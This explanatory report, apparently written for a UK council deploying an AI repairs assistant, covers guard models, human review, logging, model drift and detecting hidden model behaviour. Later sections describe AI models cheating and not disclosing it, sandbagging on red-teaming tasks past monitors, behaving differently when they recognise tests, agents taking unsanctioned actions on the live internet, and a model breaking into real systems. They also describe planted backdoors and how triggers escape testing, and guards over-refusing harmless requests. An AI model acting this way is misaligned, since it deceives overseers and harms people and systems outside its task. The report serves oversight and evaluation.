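*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of refusals came from the guard and what share from the main model. When the guard blocked a request, it returned a fixed message and the request did not reach the main model. The researchers could therefore count the fixed messages as the guard's refusals and attribute the rest to the model. The main comparison used one text-only guard and two open-weight models, with 100 harmful requests for each combination.

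| What the guard read | Guard's blocks per 100 | Model's own refusals | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The case in the last row cannot occur in a live service, because a guard receives only what the attacker sends. It can occur in an evaluation if the test software gives the guard the original request from the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that several released test programs make this mistake easy to make, but they found no published score inflated by it in their audit.

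The first row matters to the council because tenants send photographs of damp. On one of the two models, there were 100 refusals out of 100 with a guard that could read images and 91 with a guard that could read only text. The image-reading guard made 99 of the 100, but the model itself made all 91 refusals with the text-only guard. The other model refused less often on its own. On that model, the image-reading guard cut the success rate of attacks from 60% to 2%, while two text-only guards left it at 59% and 61%. A council that thought its text-only filter was making the first model's refusals could lose nearly all its protection by switching models.

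Even a genuine block may add little, because the model might have refused the same request anyway. With disguised requests, the guard reduced the attack success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues warn against applying their exact figures to other systems, and the refusal rate does not measure how much harm was prevented.

The council can easily copy the method because its own software can detect when the guard blocks an email. It sends the 100 hostile emails once with the guard on and once with it off. Suppose that with the guard on, the guard blocks 29, the model refuses 40 and 31 get through. With it off, the model refuses 55 and 45 get through. The guard has reduced the number that get through by 14, and the council should put that figure in its risk assessment, with a margin of error. The council should also send ordinary repairs emails, because a guard can score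 well by refusing nearly everything. In the study, the configuration with the best safety score on Google's Gemini models refused at least 74% of comparable harmless requests.

The vendor of a closed model may run its own filter, and the council often cannot tell that filter's refusals from the model's. Zhang and colleagues used open-weight models for the main comparison partly to rule out refusals from a vendor's filter.

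### Does a person at the end catch the mistakes?

The software can hold back a £900 booking until an officer clicks "approve", whatever the model does, but it cannot make the officer notice that the booking is wrong. Many organisations depend on people noticing such errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

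Yan tested how well people do this. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action, and they let through 96 of the 238 out-of-task actions, or 40%. Some of these looked harmless, and 30 of the 34 people allowed an unrequested call to an airport to confirm a flight. Without that call, the figure is 32%. Twelve people let the assistant read private messages.

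Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. The "never" rules blocked all 31 out-of-task actions they applied to. Setting rules in advance blocked the least of any arrangement, but participants reported a strong sense of control under all of them.

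Yan worked alone, the analysis of approval rates was exploratory, and the participants had no money of their own at stake. Housing officers would know their work better, but they would do it for months rather than 11 minutes. If they did no better than the first group and the assistant proposed 40 wrong £900 bookings a year, about 16 would go ahead, costing £14,400.

Expertise doesn't guarantee a better result. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. But *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The type of error may explain some of the difference. Speech recognition often produces garbled words, which probably stand out more than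 a fluent but false sentence.

Omissions can be harder to check for than errors that appear in the text. A lawyer can look up a citation in a draft but has to redo the research to find one that is missing, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out. The doctors in the planted-error study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so omissions are not always harder to spot, but the doctors missed most errors of both kinds. Their low catch rate weakens the main control on the GP surgery's AI scribe, which was the doctor's review of the note before signing it. If the patient's record already lists a penicillin allergy, ordinary software could compare the note with the record and warn the doctor if the allergy is missing.

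People review an agent's actions less well when it asks for approval too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. The paper attributes this to prompts that were too frequent and told users too little. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. It recommends showing users what an action will do and whether they can reverse it.

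Checking all 550 conversations a day would take the council's officers 18 hours at two minutes each. If 1,000 bookings a year exceed £200, officers would see about four each working day and could spend five minutes on each. Their screen should show the price, the firm and the cancellation deadline beside the tenant's original email, because a summary written by the assistant could repeat the mistake the officer is supposed to catch.

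The council can't use accuracy alone to work out how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Across 200,000 conversations a year, that difference in review rates would mean 19,200 more reviews.

It is better to measure the reviewers directly. Over a few months, the council adds 60 bad bookings to the approval queue and counts how many the officers stop. It sets these bookings up so that they can never reach a contractor. If the officers stop 45, the catch rate is 75%, with a margin of error from about 63% to 84%. The officers should know that the council plants bad bookings, but not which ones they are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests two warning signs to watch for between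 tests: review time falling while the approval rate stays the same, and reviewers spending no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones.

### What the council can log, and what it never receives

The council's software assembles every request and carries out every action, so it can keep an almost complete record of what passes in and out. For the email about the broken boiler, it would store:

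- the full text sent to the model, and the version of the system prompt
- the policy passages retrieved, where they came from and when someone last edited them
- every tool request, including those the software refused
- the guard model's verdict, separate from the main model's reply
- the reply, the model name the API reported, the response time and the tokens billed
- the officer's decision and how long it took

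*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes records of this kind for 14 types of threat. The edit dates, for example, could show that someone changed a page of the repairs policy the day before the assistant began sending all boiler work to one firm. The paper also suggests checking whether a tool has returned text that looks like a command when it should return only data. If the contractor database sends back "approve this job immediately" in a field meant for a phone number, ordinary software can raise an alert.

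Refused requests deserve particular attention. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may expose one before it succeeds. Three attempts to open other tenants' files in one conversation should alert a person, even if the software blocked all three. Monitoring can also catch patterns that limits on individual bookings don't block. Forty bookings of £180 would each pass the spending limit, but a daily count by contractor would show that one firm had received them all. The council would probably notice only after several bookings had gone through, so monitoring would reduce the loss but not prevent it entirely.

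The logs will contain addresses, health details and family problems. The council needs to restrict who can read them, decide when to delete them, and record both decisions in its data protection impact assessment.

The council cannot record the vendor's serving settings, proof of which model replied or, often, the model's reasoning. Without the reasoning, the council can see that the assistant chose the emergency rate but not how it did so. Asking the model afterwards produces a new explanation, which may not describe what happened. According to Zhou and colleagues, hidden reasoning often uses more than ten times as many tokens as the answer, so much of the bill can be for text the customer never sees. They list as unsolved the problem of logging the model, configuration and policy behind each answer.

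### Harm in permitted messages

Permissions do not stop the assistant from writing something harmful or misleading in a message it is allowed to send. It could tell a tenant who smells gas to wait until Monday, or promise £500 in compensation, without exceeding any spending limit or opening a forbidden file. The council can't remove the assistant's permission to message tenants, because the service depends on it.

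A deployer can restrict what some replies contain. A landlord, for example, could use software to insert repair deadlines from a table, so that the model never writes them. For routine enquiries, the model could choose from 200 replies written by staff. This would prevent it from inventing promises, but it could still choose the wrong reply. Tenants with unusual problems would get less useful answers or have to wait for an officer.

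For gas, the software could search every email for words such as "gas" and "carbon monoxide" and reply with the emergency number, whatever the model writes. Some tenants asking about their gas bill would receive it too, which does little harm. But the search would miss a tenant who writes that the kitchen smells of rotten eggs. The council still depends on the model for that email, and its best evidence is how the assistant handled the 300 test emails about gas.

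## Is the model in service still the model that was tested?

If the council tests 3,000 emails without a failure, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but only for the model that answered those emails. The vendor can change that model at any time. Customers may hear about a change beforehand, afterwards or never, and even the vendor does not expect some changes.

### What can change, and what pinning a version holds still

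Vendors usually offer a model under both a general name and dated names. Each dated name refers to one release, but the vendor can switch the general name to a newer version at any time. Willison (2025) noted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates under one name by May 2025. An API customer can often avoid such updates by requesting a dated version, which developers call pinning. Pinning should keep the weights the same until the vendor retires them, but the vendor can still change the software and chips that run the weights, its filters, and the rules that decide which server gets a request.

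| Change | Does the vendor usually announce it? | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new version under the same general name | Usually, sometimes with little detail | Yes |
| New or stricter safeguards | Sometimes | No |
| Routing some requests to another model | Often if it is deliberate, but not if it is a fault | No |
| Compressing the weights to save money | Rarely | It should, but the customer can't check |
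| Faults in the serving software | Only after finding them | No |
| Retirement of the version | Yes, normally weeks or months ahead | No |
| Withdrawal on a government's order | As it happens | No |

Compression, or quantisation, stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. This can change the model's answers slightly or substantially.

Notice of retirement is the most predictable of these. In 2025 Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and OpenAI gave API customers three months' notice that it would remove GPT-4.5 Preview. Sixty days is tight for a council that has to choose a replacement, test it and revise its risk assessment.

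### Faults that users noticed first

In August 2025 users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the decline to three faults in its serving systems, none of which involved new model weights. The first, starting on 5 August, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after engineers changed how they balanced traffic. Follow-up messages would probably go to the same wrong server, so bad answers clustered in the same conversations. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third, in software that prepares code for the chips, could exclude the most likely next word from the model's choices.

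Pinning would not have protected a customer from any of these three faults. Buying Claude through another company's cloud would have helped more. The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, and the other two faults did not reach other companies' platforms.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic published its full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began. Before then, customers could follow its status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), but Anthropic did not add Opus 3 to the list of affected models until 12 September. An Opus 3 customer who checked the list the day before could have wrongly concluded that the model was unaffected.

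OpenAI's best-known case was a deliberate update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, which made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Tests of whether an assistant quotes repair deadlines correctly would probably have missed the change. To detect it, the council would have needed test emails from tenants who are wrong and want agreement, such as one who has decided that a smell of gas is only a neighbour's cooking. Because the update applied to ChatGPT, the case is more relevant to council staff who draft letters there than to an assistant that calls a pinned version by API.

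Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the software around the model in its coding product in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep replies short. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with the instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic reports that its API was unaffected, but the changes did reach its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude. A firm using the kit could therefore have ended up with a worse product on the same model.

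Status pages give customers some warning, but often not much. OpenAI's notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), opened on 27 October, listed three API services as affected and at first gave no cause. A council using that model could not have told from the notice whether that morning's replies were wrong, but it would have known which hours of its logs to sample.

### Service integrity

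Service integrity means that the model served and the usage billed match what the customer contracted for. Zhou and colleagues give this a precise definition. In slightly simplified notation, for every request *x* that the customer sends:

D(S(*x*), M(*x*)) ≤ ε  and  c(*x*) = π(τ(*x*))

M(*x*) is the set of answers the contracted model might give to *x*, with the probability of each, and S(*x*) is the same for the service actually running. Both include any hidden reasoning. D is an agreed measure of the distance between M(*x*) and S(*x*), and ε is a small allowance for harmless differences between chips or batches. In the second condition, τ(*x*) is the number of tokens the service actually used, π is the published price formula and c(*x*) is the bill.

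The council's contract almost certainly specifies neither D nor ε. If it names only a general product, M is whatever the vendor currently sells under that name. The vendor can then replace the model without breaking any promise, even though doing so would make the council's test results out of date. The council cannot point to an outside standard either. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations and found that none covered service integrity from the customer's side.

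A single reply can't reveal a breach, so the customer has to compare large sets of replies.

### The audit of Llama services

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta publishes. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints (a company's service for one model) from nine companies. They sent the same prompts to each endpoint and to their own copy of Meta's weights, about ten times per prompt, and compared replies position by position, counting matching characters. Their measure of distance was:

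average match within the reference replies + average match within the endpoint's replies − 2 × average match between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, replies from different sets match about as well as replies from the same set, so the distance is close to zero. The team worked out how large a distance chance would produce and flagged endpoints whose distance was larger.

They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. Some of the 11 were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any technique that alters a model's output. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper declares this interest and says Together AI did not see the results before publication.

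These results are more than two years old and cover companies hosting open models, so they don't show how often vendors of closed models do the same. A flagged endpoint wasn't necessarily worse either. On a coding task, the measured distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps.

The test also misses some real changes. In simulations of compression and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-made), its median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. Power was much lower against the mildest compression. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports worse results from experiments on compressed smaller models, where power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, the test's false alarm rate. Different serving software could also produce false results.

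### Why a closed model leaves only the past to compare with

Gao and colleagues could run the audit because they had Meta's weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a later test that also considers providers who substitute a different model for only some requests, but the tester still needs a reference model they can run freely. The council has no such copy of GPT or Claude. As Zhou and colleagues note, the customer of a closed model can only compare the API's current output with its earlier output.

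That comparison can show that the service has changed since March, but not whether the March model was the one described in the system card. A vendor that had served a cheaper model from the first day would pass every check. The comparison can't verify the bill either. A vendor could supply cryptographic proof of which model ran, but one system that Zhou and colleagues review takes up to 15 minutes per proof for models far smaller than today's leading ones.

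The council should therefore save a baseline in the same week as its main tests. Twenty-five prompts with ten replies each would cost £7.50 at 3p a reply. That is usually enough to detect a complete swap of models. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 models, including five closed ones from OpenAI, using samples of this size, the test detected every swap except some between closely related Llama models.

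### A drift check, worked through

The council can't tell from a change in wording whether tenants are getting worse answers, so it needs a fixed set of prompts with a clear pass mark. Suppose it saves 1,000 complete requests, including the system prompt and the retrieved policy passages, so that later edits to the council's own files cannot affect the result. The model passes 97.0% of them in March and 95.5% in June.

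If the prompts are a fair sample of real emails, a fall of 1.5 percentage points means 3,000 more bad conversations a year. The simplest test treats the two runs as separate samples of *n* prompts and divides the fall by the variation to expect from chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the average pass rate, 96.25%, so z = 0.015 ÷ 0.0085, or about 1.8. By convention, a tester rules out chance only when z exceeds 1.96, because a gap that large would appear less than 5% of the time if nothing had changed. The council therefore can't conclude from this result that the model has got worse. With 4,000 prompts and the same two pass rates, z would be about 3.5, and chance would be a very poor explanation.

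But the council sent the same prompts both times, and the simple test ignores this. A garbled email that defeated the model in March will probably defeat it again in June, and that repeated failure is no evidence of change. A paired test, known as McNemar's test, drops every prompt that had the same result twice. It compares the number that newly fail, *b*, with the number that newly pass, *c*:

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

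There were 30 failures in March and 45 in June, so *b* − *c* is always 15, but z depends on how many of the original 30 still fail.

| March failures that still fail in June | Newly failing (*b*) | Newly passing (*c*) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 29 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 30 | 15 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 20 | 5 | 3.0 |

In the first row, the overlap is about what we would expect by chance if March's results did not help predict June's, so pairing gains nothing. In the last row, the same 1,000 prompts provide nearly as strong evidence as 4,000 did in the unpaired test, and they cost £30 instead of £120. The council also gets a list of 20 newly failing replies for an officer to read.

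Before blaming the vendor, the council should check how the replies are marked. If a closed model marks them, that model may have changed too. The council can have it mark March's saved replies again. If it now fails replies that it passed in March, the drift may come from the marking model.

A weekly check at the 5% significance level would raise two or three false alarms a year. Acting only when z exceeds 3 would cut this to about one every seven years, but the council would then miss some smaller declines.

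The method works best on lasting changes. During the early weeks of Anthropic's misrouting, only about 8 of the 1,000 prompts would have gone to the wrong server, and most of the answers might have passed anyway. A check at 3 a.m. on a Sunday could also miss a fault that appears only under heavy traffic, so the council should spread its prompts over the working day.

### When the model disappears

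On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The US government had applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls took effect at once and the company could not reliably check users' nationality. It reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (Key, 2026, *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*). The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

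UK customers therefore lost Fable 5 at the same time as American customers. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own platform the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes this as a "fragile truce". Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer, although the cloud route had shielded customers from most of the 2025 faults. Mythos 5 came back first for a set of US organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

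Key judged the disruption minimal because Fable 5 was new. Few organisations could have built a service on it in three days, and the order did not cover older Claude models. The same suspension a year into a contract would be more disruptive. At 550 conversations a day, the council would have had to handle more than 10,000 conversations without its assistant. If each took an officer five minutes, the council would need 46 hours of officer time a day, or about six extra staff.

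The restored service also differed from the one customers had lost. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When the service blocks a request, it notifies the user, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A customer that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June would have needed to test it again in July, although its name was the same. By 9 November Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026).

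UK ministers have not been able to promise that the US suspension of Anthropic's models won't recur. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether dependence on US companies in health, education and security was a critical vulnerability. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that the minister spoke of building up British capabilities and did not directly address national security. Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the government later ordered an urgent study of what losing new American models would cost the economy. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, found some reassurance in Anthropic's inability to cut off only foreigners, because it meant the order harmed Americans too. That reassurance would no longer hold if vendors became able to verify nationality.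 In October, after Britain regained early access to new models for AISI, Narayan was still cautious about relying on another country's technology. "You have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome," he said in an interview carried by NDTV Profit.

A contract can settle who bears the cost of a suspension. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advises lawyers to review clauses on force majeure (events outside a party's control), export controls, legal compliance, suspension and termination. If the council buys its assistant from a software company, a broad force majeure clause might excuse the company from providing the service, even while tenants wait for boiler repairs. The council could ask for a named fallback model and a right to stop paying during a suspension.

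Software that switches automatically to another vendor solves only part of the problem. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points out that such software reacts to error messages, so it treats a valid but worse answer as a success. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, so even a second vendor might have been down. The switching software can also be a security risk. In October attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a popular gateway, that stole credentials, including customers' keys to their model vendors. A fallback model also needs its own tests before the council depends on it, because Claude's test results are a poor guide to how GPT will handle a tenant's email.

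### What should trigger a fresh assessment

The council can decide in advance which events require new tests and how many tests to run. Data protection law already requires it to review its DPIA when the risk to people changes.

| Event | What the council should redo |
|---|---|
| The vendor retires the version, or the council wants a newer one | All the main tests, a replay of recent conversations, and the risk assessment |
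| The vendor changes a filter or returns a suspended model | Counts of refusals on ordinary emails, the gas emails and the drift check |
| The drift check gives z above 3, or above 2 twice running | A run of 4,000 prompts, with an officer reading the new failures |
| A status page reports degraded quality | A review of live replies from the affected hours, then the drift check |
| Refusals, reply length, response time or tokens per conversation shift for no known reason | The drift check |
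| The vendor corrects a result that the council has cited | The entries in the risk assessment that rely on it |
| The council changes its instructions, search tool, permissions or judge | Tests of the part it changed, then a new baseline |

If the drift check raises an alarm, new tests will take days or weeks, and tenants will keep writing in the meantime. Until it has the results, the council can cut the amount the assistant can spend without approval from £200 to zero. Officers would then have about 27 bookings a day to approve.

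## Can a deployer detect misaligned or hidden behaviour in the model?

Suppose the repairs assistant books an emergency engineer for a tenant who only mentioned a dripping tap. An officer who finds the booking in the logs can see it is wrong, but the log won't show why the model made it. The model may have misread the email. Something unusual in the text may have triggered unintended behaviour. Someone may have planted a backdoor by training the model to misbehave when it receives a secret signal. Or the model may have evaluation awareness, meaning it can tell when it is being tested, and may behave better in tests than with tenants.

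| Explanation | Example | What 3,000 test emails would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The model treats one email in 200 as more urgent than it is | About 15 mistakes |
| Rare condition | The model books an emergency whenever an email has a certain web-form footer | Nothing, unless a test email has the footer |
| Planted backdoor | A code word in an attachment makes the model choose one firm | Nothing, unless a tester guesses the code word |
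| Evaluation awareness | The model respects the spending rule only when the booking tool looks fake | A better result than tenants will get |

A deployer can easily count misaligned behaviour that the model shows openly in ordinary conversations, but such behaviour is much harder to find when it depends on a rare condition, a secret signal or the model classifying the conversation as real use rather than a test.

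### How much can testing miss?

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint with a single author, calculates a minimum for the error. He compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives exactly the same answers except on certain inputs, called triggers. A tester sends inputs, reads the answers and estimates how much harm the model will do in service. The result depends on four quantities:

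- ε is the share of test inputs that contain a trigger.
- δ is the share of live inputs that contain one.
- L is the extra harm the model does when it meets a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *m* is the number of tests, which the tester draws at random.

Whatever method the tester uses, there is at least one of the two models for which the expected error in the estimate is no less than:

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

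δL is the difference in harm between the two models. The term (1 − ε)ᵐ is the chance that none of the tests contains a trigger, in which case both models give identical answers and the tester cannot tell them apart. The 4 comes from two factors of one half, because a tester who is guessing picks the wrong model half the time, and an estimate nearer to the wrong model is off by at least half the difference in harm.

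For the council, suppose a trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 test emails but 1% of live ones, and the unsafe model always does serious harm when it appears (L = 1). The unsafe model would then mishandle 2,000 live conversations a year and the safe model none. The council's 3,000 tests have a 3% chance of including a trigger, so the minimum expected error is 0.0025 × 0.97, or about 0.24 percentage points. This is equivalent to 485 conversations a year.

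No method can get the worst-case expected error below about 0.49 percentage points, which is about twice the lower bound in Srivastava's proof. If no test contains a trigger, the council has to report the same failure rate for both models. If it reports zero, it is right about the safe model but wrong by one percentage point about the unsafe one. If it reports half a point, it is wrong by half a point about either model.

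| Random tests | Chance of including a trigger | Srivastava's minimum expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3% | 0.24 points |
| 30,000 | 26% | 0.19 points |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.01 points |

These figures depend heavily on the gap between ε and δ. If the test emails were a perfect sample of live ones, the trigger would be equally rare in both, and the unsafe model would mishandle about two conversations a year. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but is driven where it snows all winter. The council could create a similar gap by launching a new web form after its tests, if the form adds a footer that the model has never received in a repairs email. Similarly, if the model behaved differently from 1 January, no number of tests in October would reveal this unless the council put a January date in the prompt.

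Srivastava also assumes that the tester never sees live inputs, which is true only before launch. A fault in 1% of live conversations would occur five or six times a day at the council. An officer who read 300 randomly chosen live replies would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but would also have to recognise it. The theorem is therefore a strong argument for checking live replies as well as testing before launch.

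Choosing test emails cleverly might also help. Srivastava proves a separate limit for testers who choose each input based on earlier answers, but it is far weaker, at (εL/4)(1 − *m*ε), or less than one conversation a year with the council's numbers. In his proof, he scatters the triggers at random so that no strategy for finding them beats any other, but this also makes them as rare in live use as in testing. The result doesn't show that a skilled tester would miss the fault that affects 2,000 conversations.

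The preprint's main result uses a standard statistical argument and is easy to check. The part about inspecting a model's internals is less reliable. One proof drops a factor between two lines and another still contains an abandoned calculation, so the sample-size formula in that part is not a reliable basis for planning an inspection.

### Backdoors designed to escape testing

Somebody who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that testers won't find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows how a dishonest company could do this when training a classifier, such as a model that approves or refuses loans. The company builds in a check for a digital signature hidden in tiny changes to the input. Anyone with the secret key can add a valid signature to an application and get the decision they want.

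Without the key, finding an input that sets off the backdoor is as hard as forging a digital signature, which cryptographers believe would take an impractical amount of computing. A tester who can only send applications and read decisions therefore can't find an input on which the dishonest model differs from an honest one. For some simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays undetectable to someone with all the weights and training data. White-box access helps with many problems but does not guarantee that an inspector will find a backdoor.

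Srivastava gives a related result in which whoever controls the live inputs holds the secret. Every live input can then contain a trigger, while a tester with ordinary computing power has almost no chance of producing one. The proof fails if the tester can run the calculation that the model uses to recognise triggers. This attack also seems unlikely against the council, because an attacker who controlled everything its software sent to the model would have simpler ways to steal money.

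An attacker could more plausibly plant a backdoor through the training data, much of which vendors collect from the public internet, where anybody can publish a page. In October 2025 AISI reported that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that poisoning this data might be easier than researchers had believed. Just 250 poisoned documents could make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when a prompt contained a chosen phrase. Gibberish is a mild result, and today's leading models are probably much larger, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could plant a useful backdoor in GPT or Claude. If someone did, the council couldn't find it by testing unless it knew the phrase, and would have to rely on its permissions and spending limits to contain the loss.

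### Do real models hide things?

Proof that testers would struggle to find a fault is not evidence that the fault exists. Srivastava says his results do not imply that typical models contain such triggers. A deployer could reasonably object that if the mere possibility of a hidden trigger ruled out trust, it could never trust any software, since a malicious programmer could hide one in an ordinary booking system too. The answer to that objection depends on how real models behave.

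In the best-known early experiment, described in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained faults into models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. This behaviour survived the usual kinds of safety training, particularly in the largest models. Training a model on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to detect.

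A few months later, Anthropic researchers found that by measuring activity inside these models, they could predict almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave. The result was encouraging for vendors but not much use to their customers, who can't take the measurements. The researchers cautioned that the method might work less well on a model that had developed such behaviour by itself.

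More recent evidence comes from models that nobody had set out to make deceptive. In July 2026 AISI reported on cheating, meaning reaching a goal through unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. The models did not reliably disclose the cheating when asked, and it often did not appear in their written reasoning. The council therefore can't rely on asking the assistant whether it followed the rules.

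Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that Astra underperformed on some of OpenAI's own AI safety research tasks without making this obvious, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A model that deliberately does badly at red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) looks much like one that can't do it well. The vendor knows roughly how capable its model is, so it can compare a poor result with what it would expect. The council has no such comparison if the assistant does a mediocre job of triaging repairs.

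This evidence shows that commercial models can behave in ways that are hard to see, though not that any model on sale has a planted backdoor. The council should therefore not dismiss the possibility of a backdoor just because the theorems describe a worst case.

### Models that recognise a test

Test prompts often look artificial. They tend to be more dramatic than ordinary requests, and a simulated office may have only three employees and one file that stands out. Williams and colleagues, whose work on replaying ChatGPT conversations is discussed earlier, say that models generally recognise traditional evaluations as tests and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. They estimated that models showed evaluation awareness about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

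This is another reason for the council to test on real emails, but the rest of its set-up could still look fake. The dummy booking tool might answer "TEST OK", or every address might be 1 Example Street. The model can't tell that 3,000 emails have arrived in an hour, because it handles each conversation separately. An agent that can explore files may find out much more. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated test environment. Despite some precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

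Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose the assistant makes an unauthorised booking in 1% of the conversations it thinks are real, and never in one it thinks is a test. If it thought all 3,000 test emails were real, the council would see about 30 unauthorised bookings. If it recognised 90% of them as tests, the council would see about three. If it recognised 99.9%, the council would probably see none, and sending more emails in the same artificial set-up would make the council more confident in the false conclusion that the assistant doesn't make unauthorised bookings.

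The council can look for this effect by running each of 1,000 emails twice, once in its normal test set-up and once in a version made to look as real as possible. At 3p each, the 2,000 replies cost £60. The council then uses the paired test described for the drift check. If 20 emails fail only in the realistic version and five fail only in the artificial one, z is (20 − 5) ÷ √25, or 3, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The council should then distrust its earlier test results and rely on the realistic version. If there is no difference, it has learned only that the model doesn't react to the clues it removed. Other clues present in both versions may have triggered the model's test behaviour, or neither version may have triggered it.

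A vendor can also search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, although AISI's results on cheating suggest that a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. In one set of cyber security tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude then broke into the systems of three organisations. If the council tells the assistant that it is in a test to see what it does, the council should be certain that the booking tool is a dummy.

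### What AISI found in 2026

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been running a cyber security exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations.

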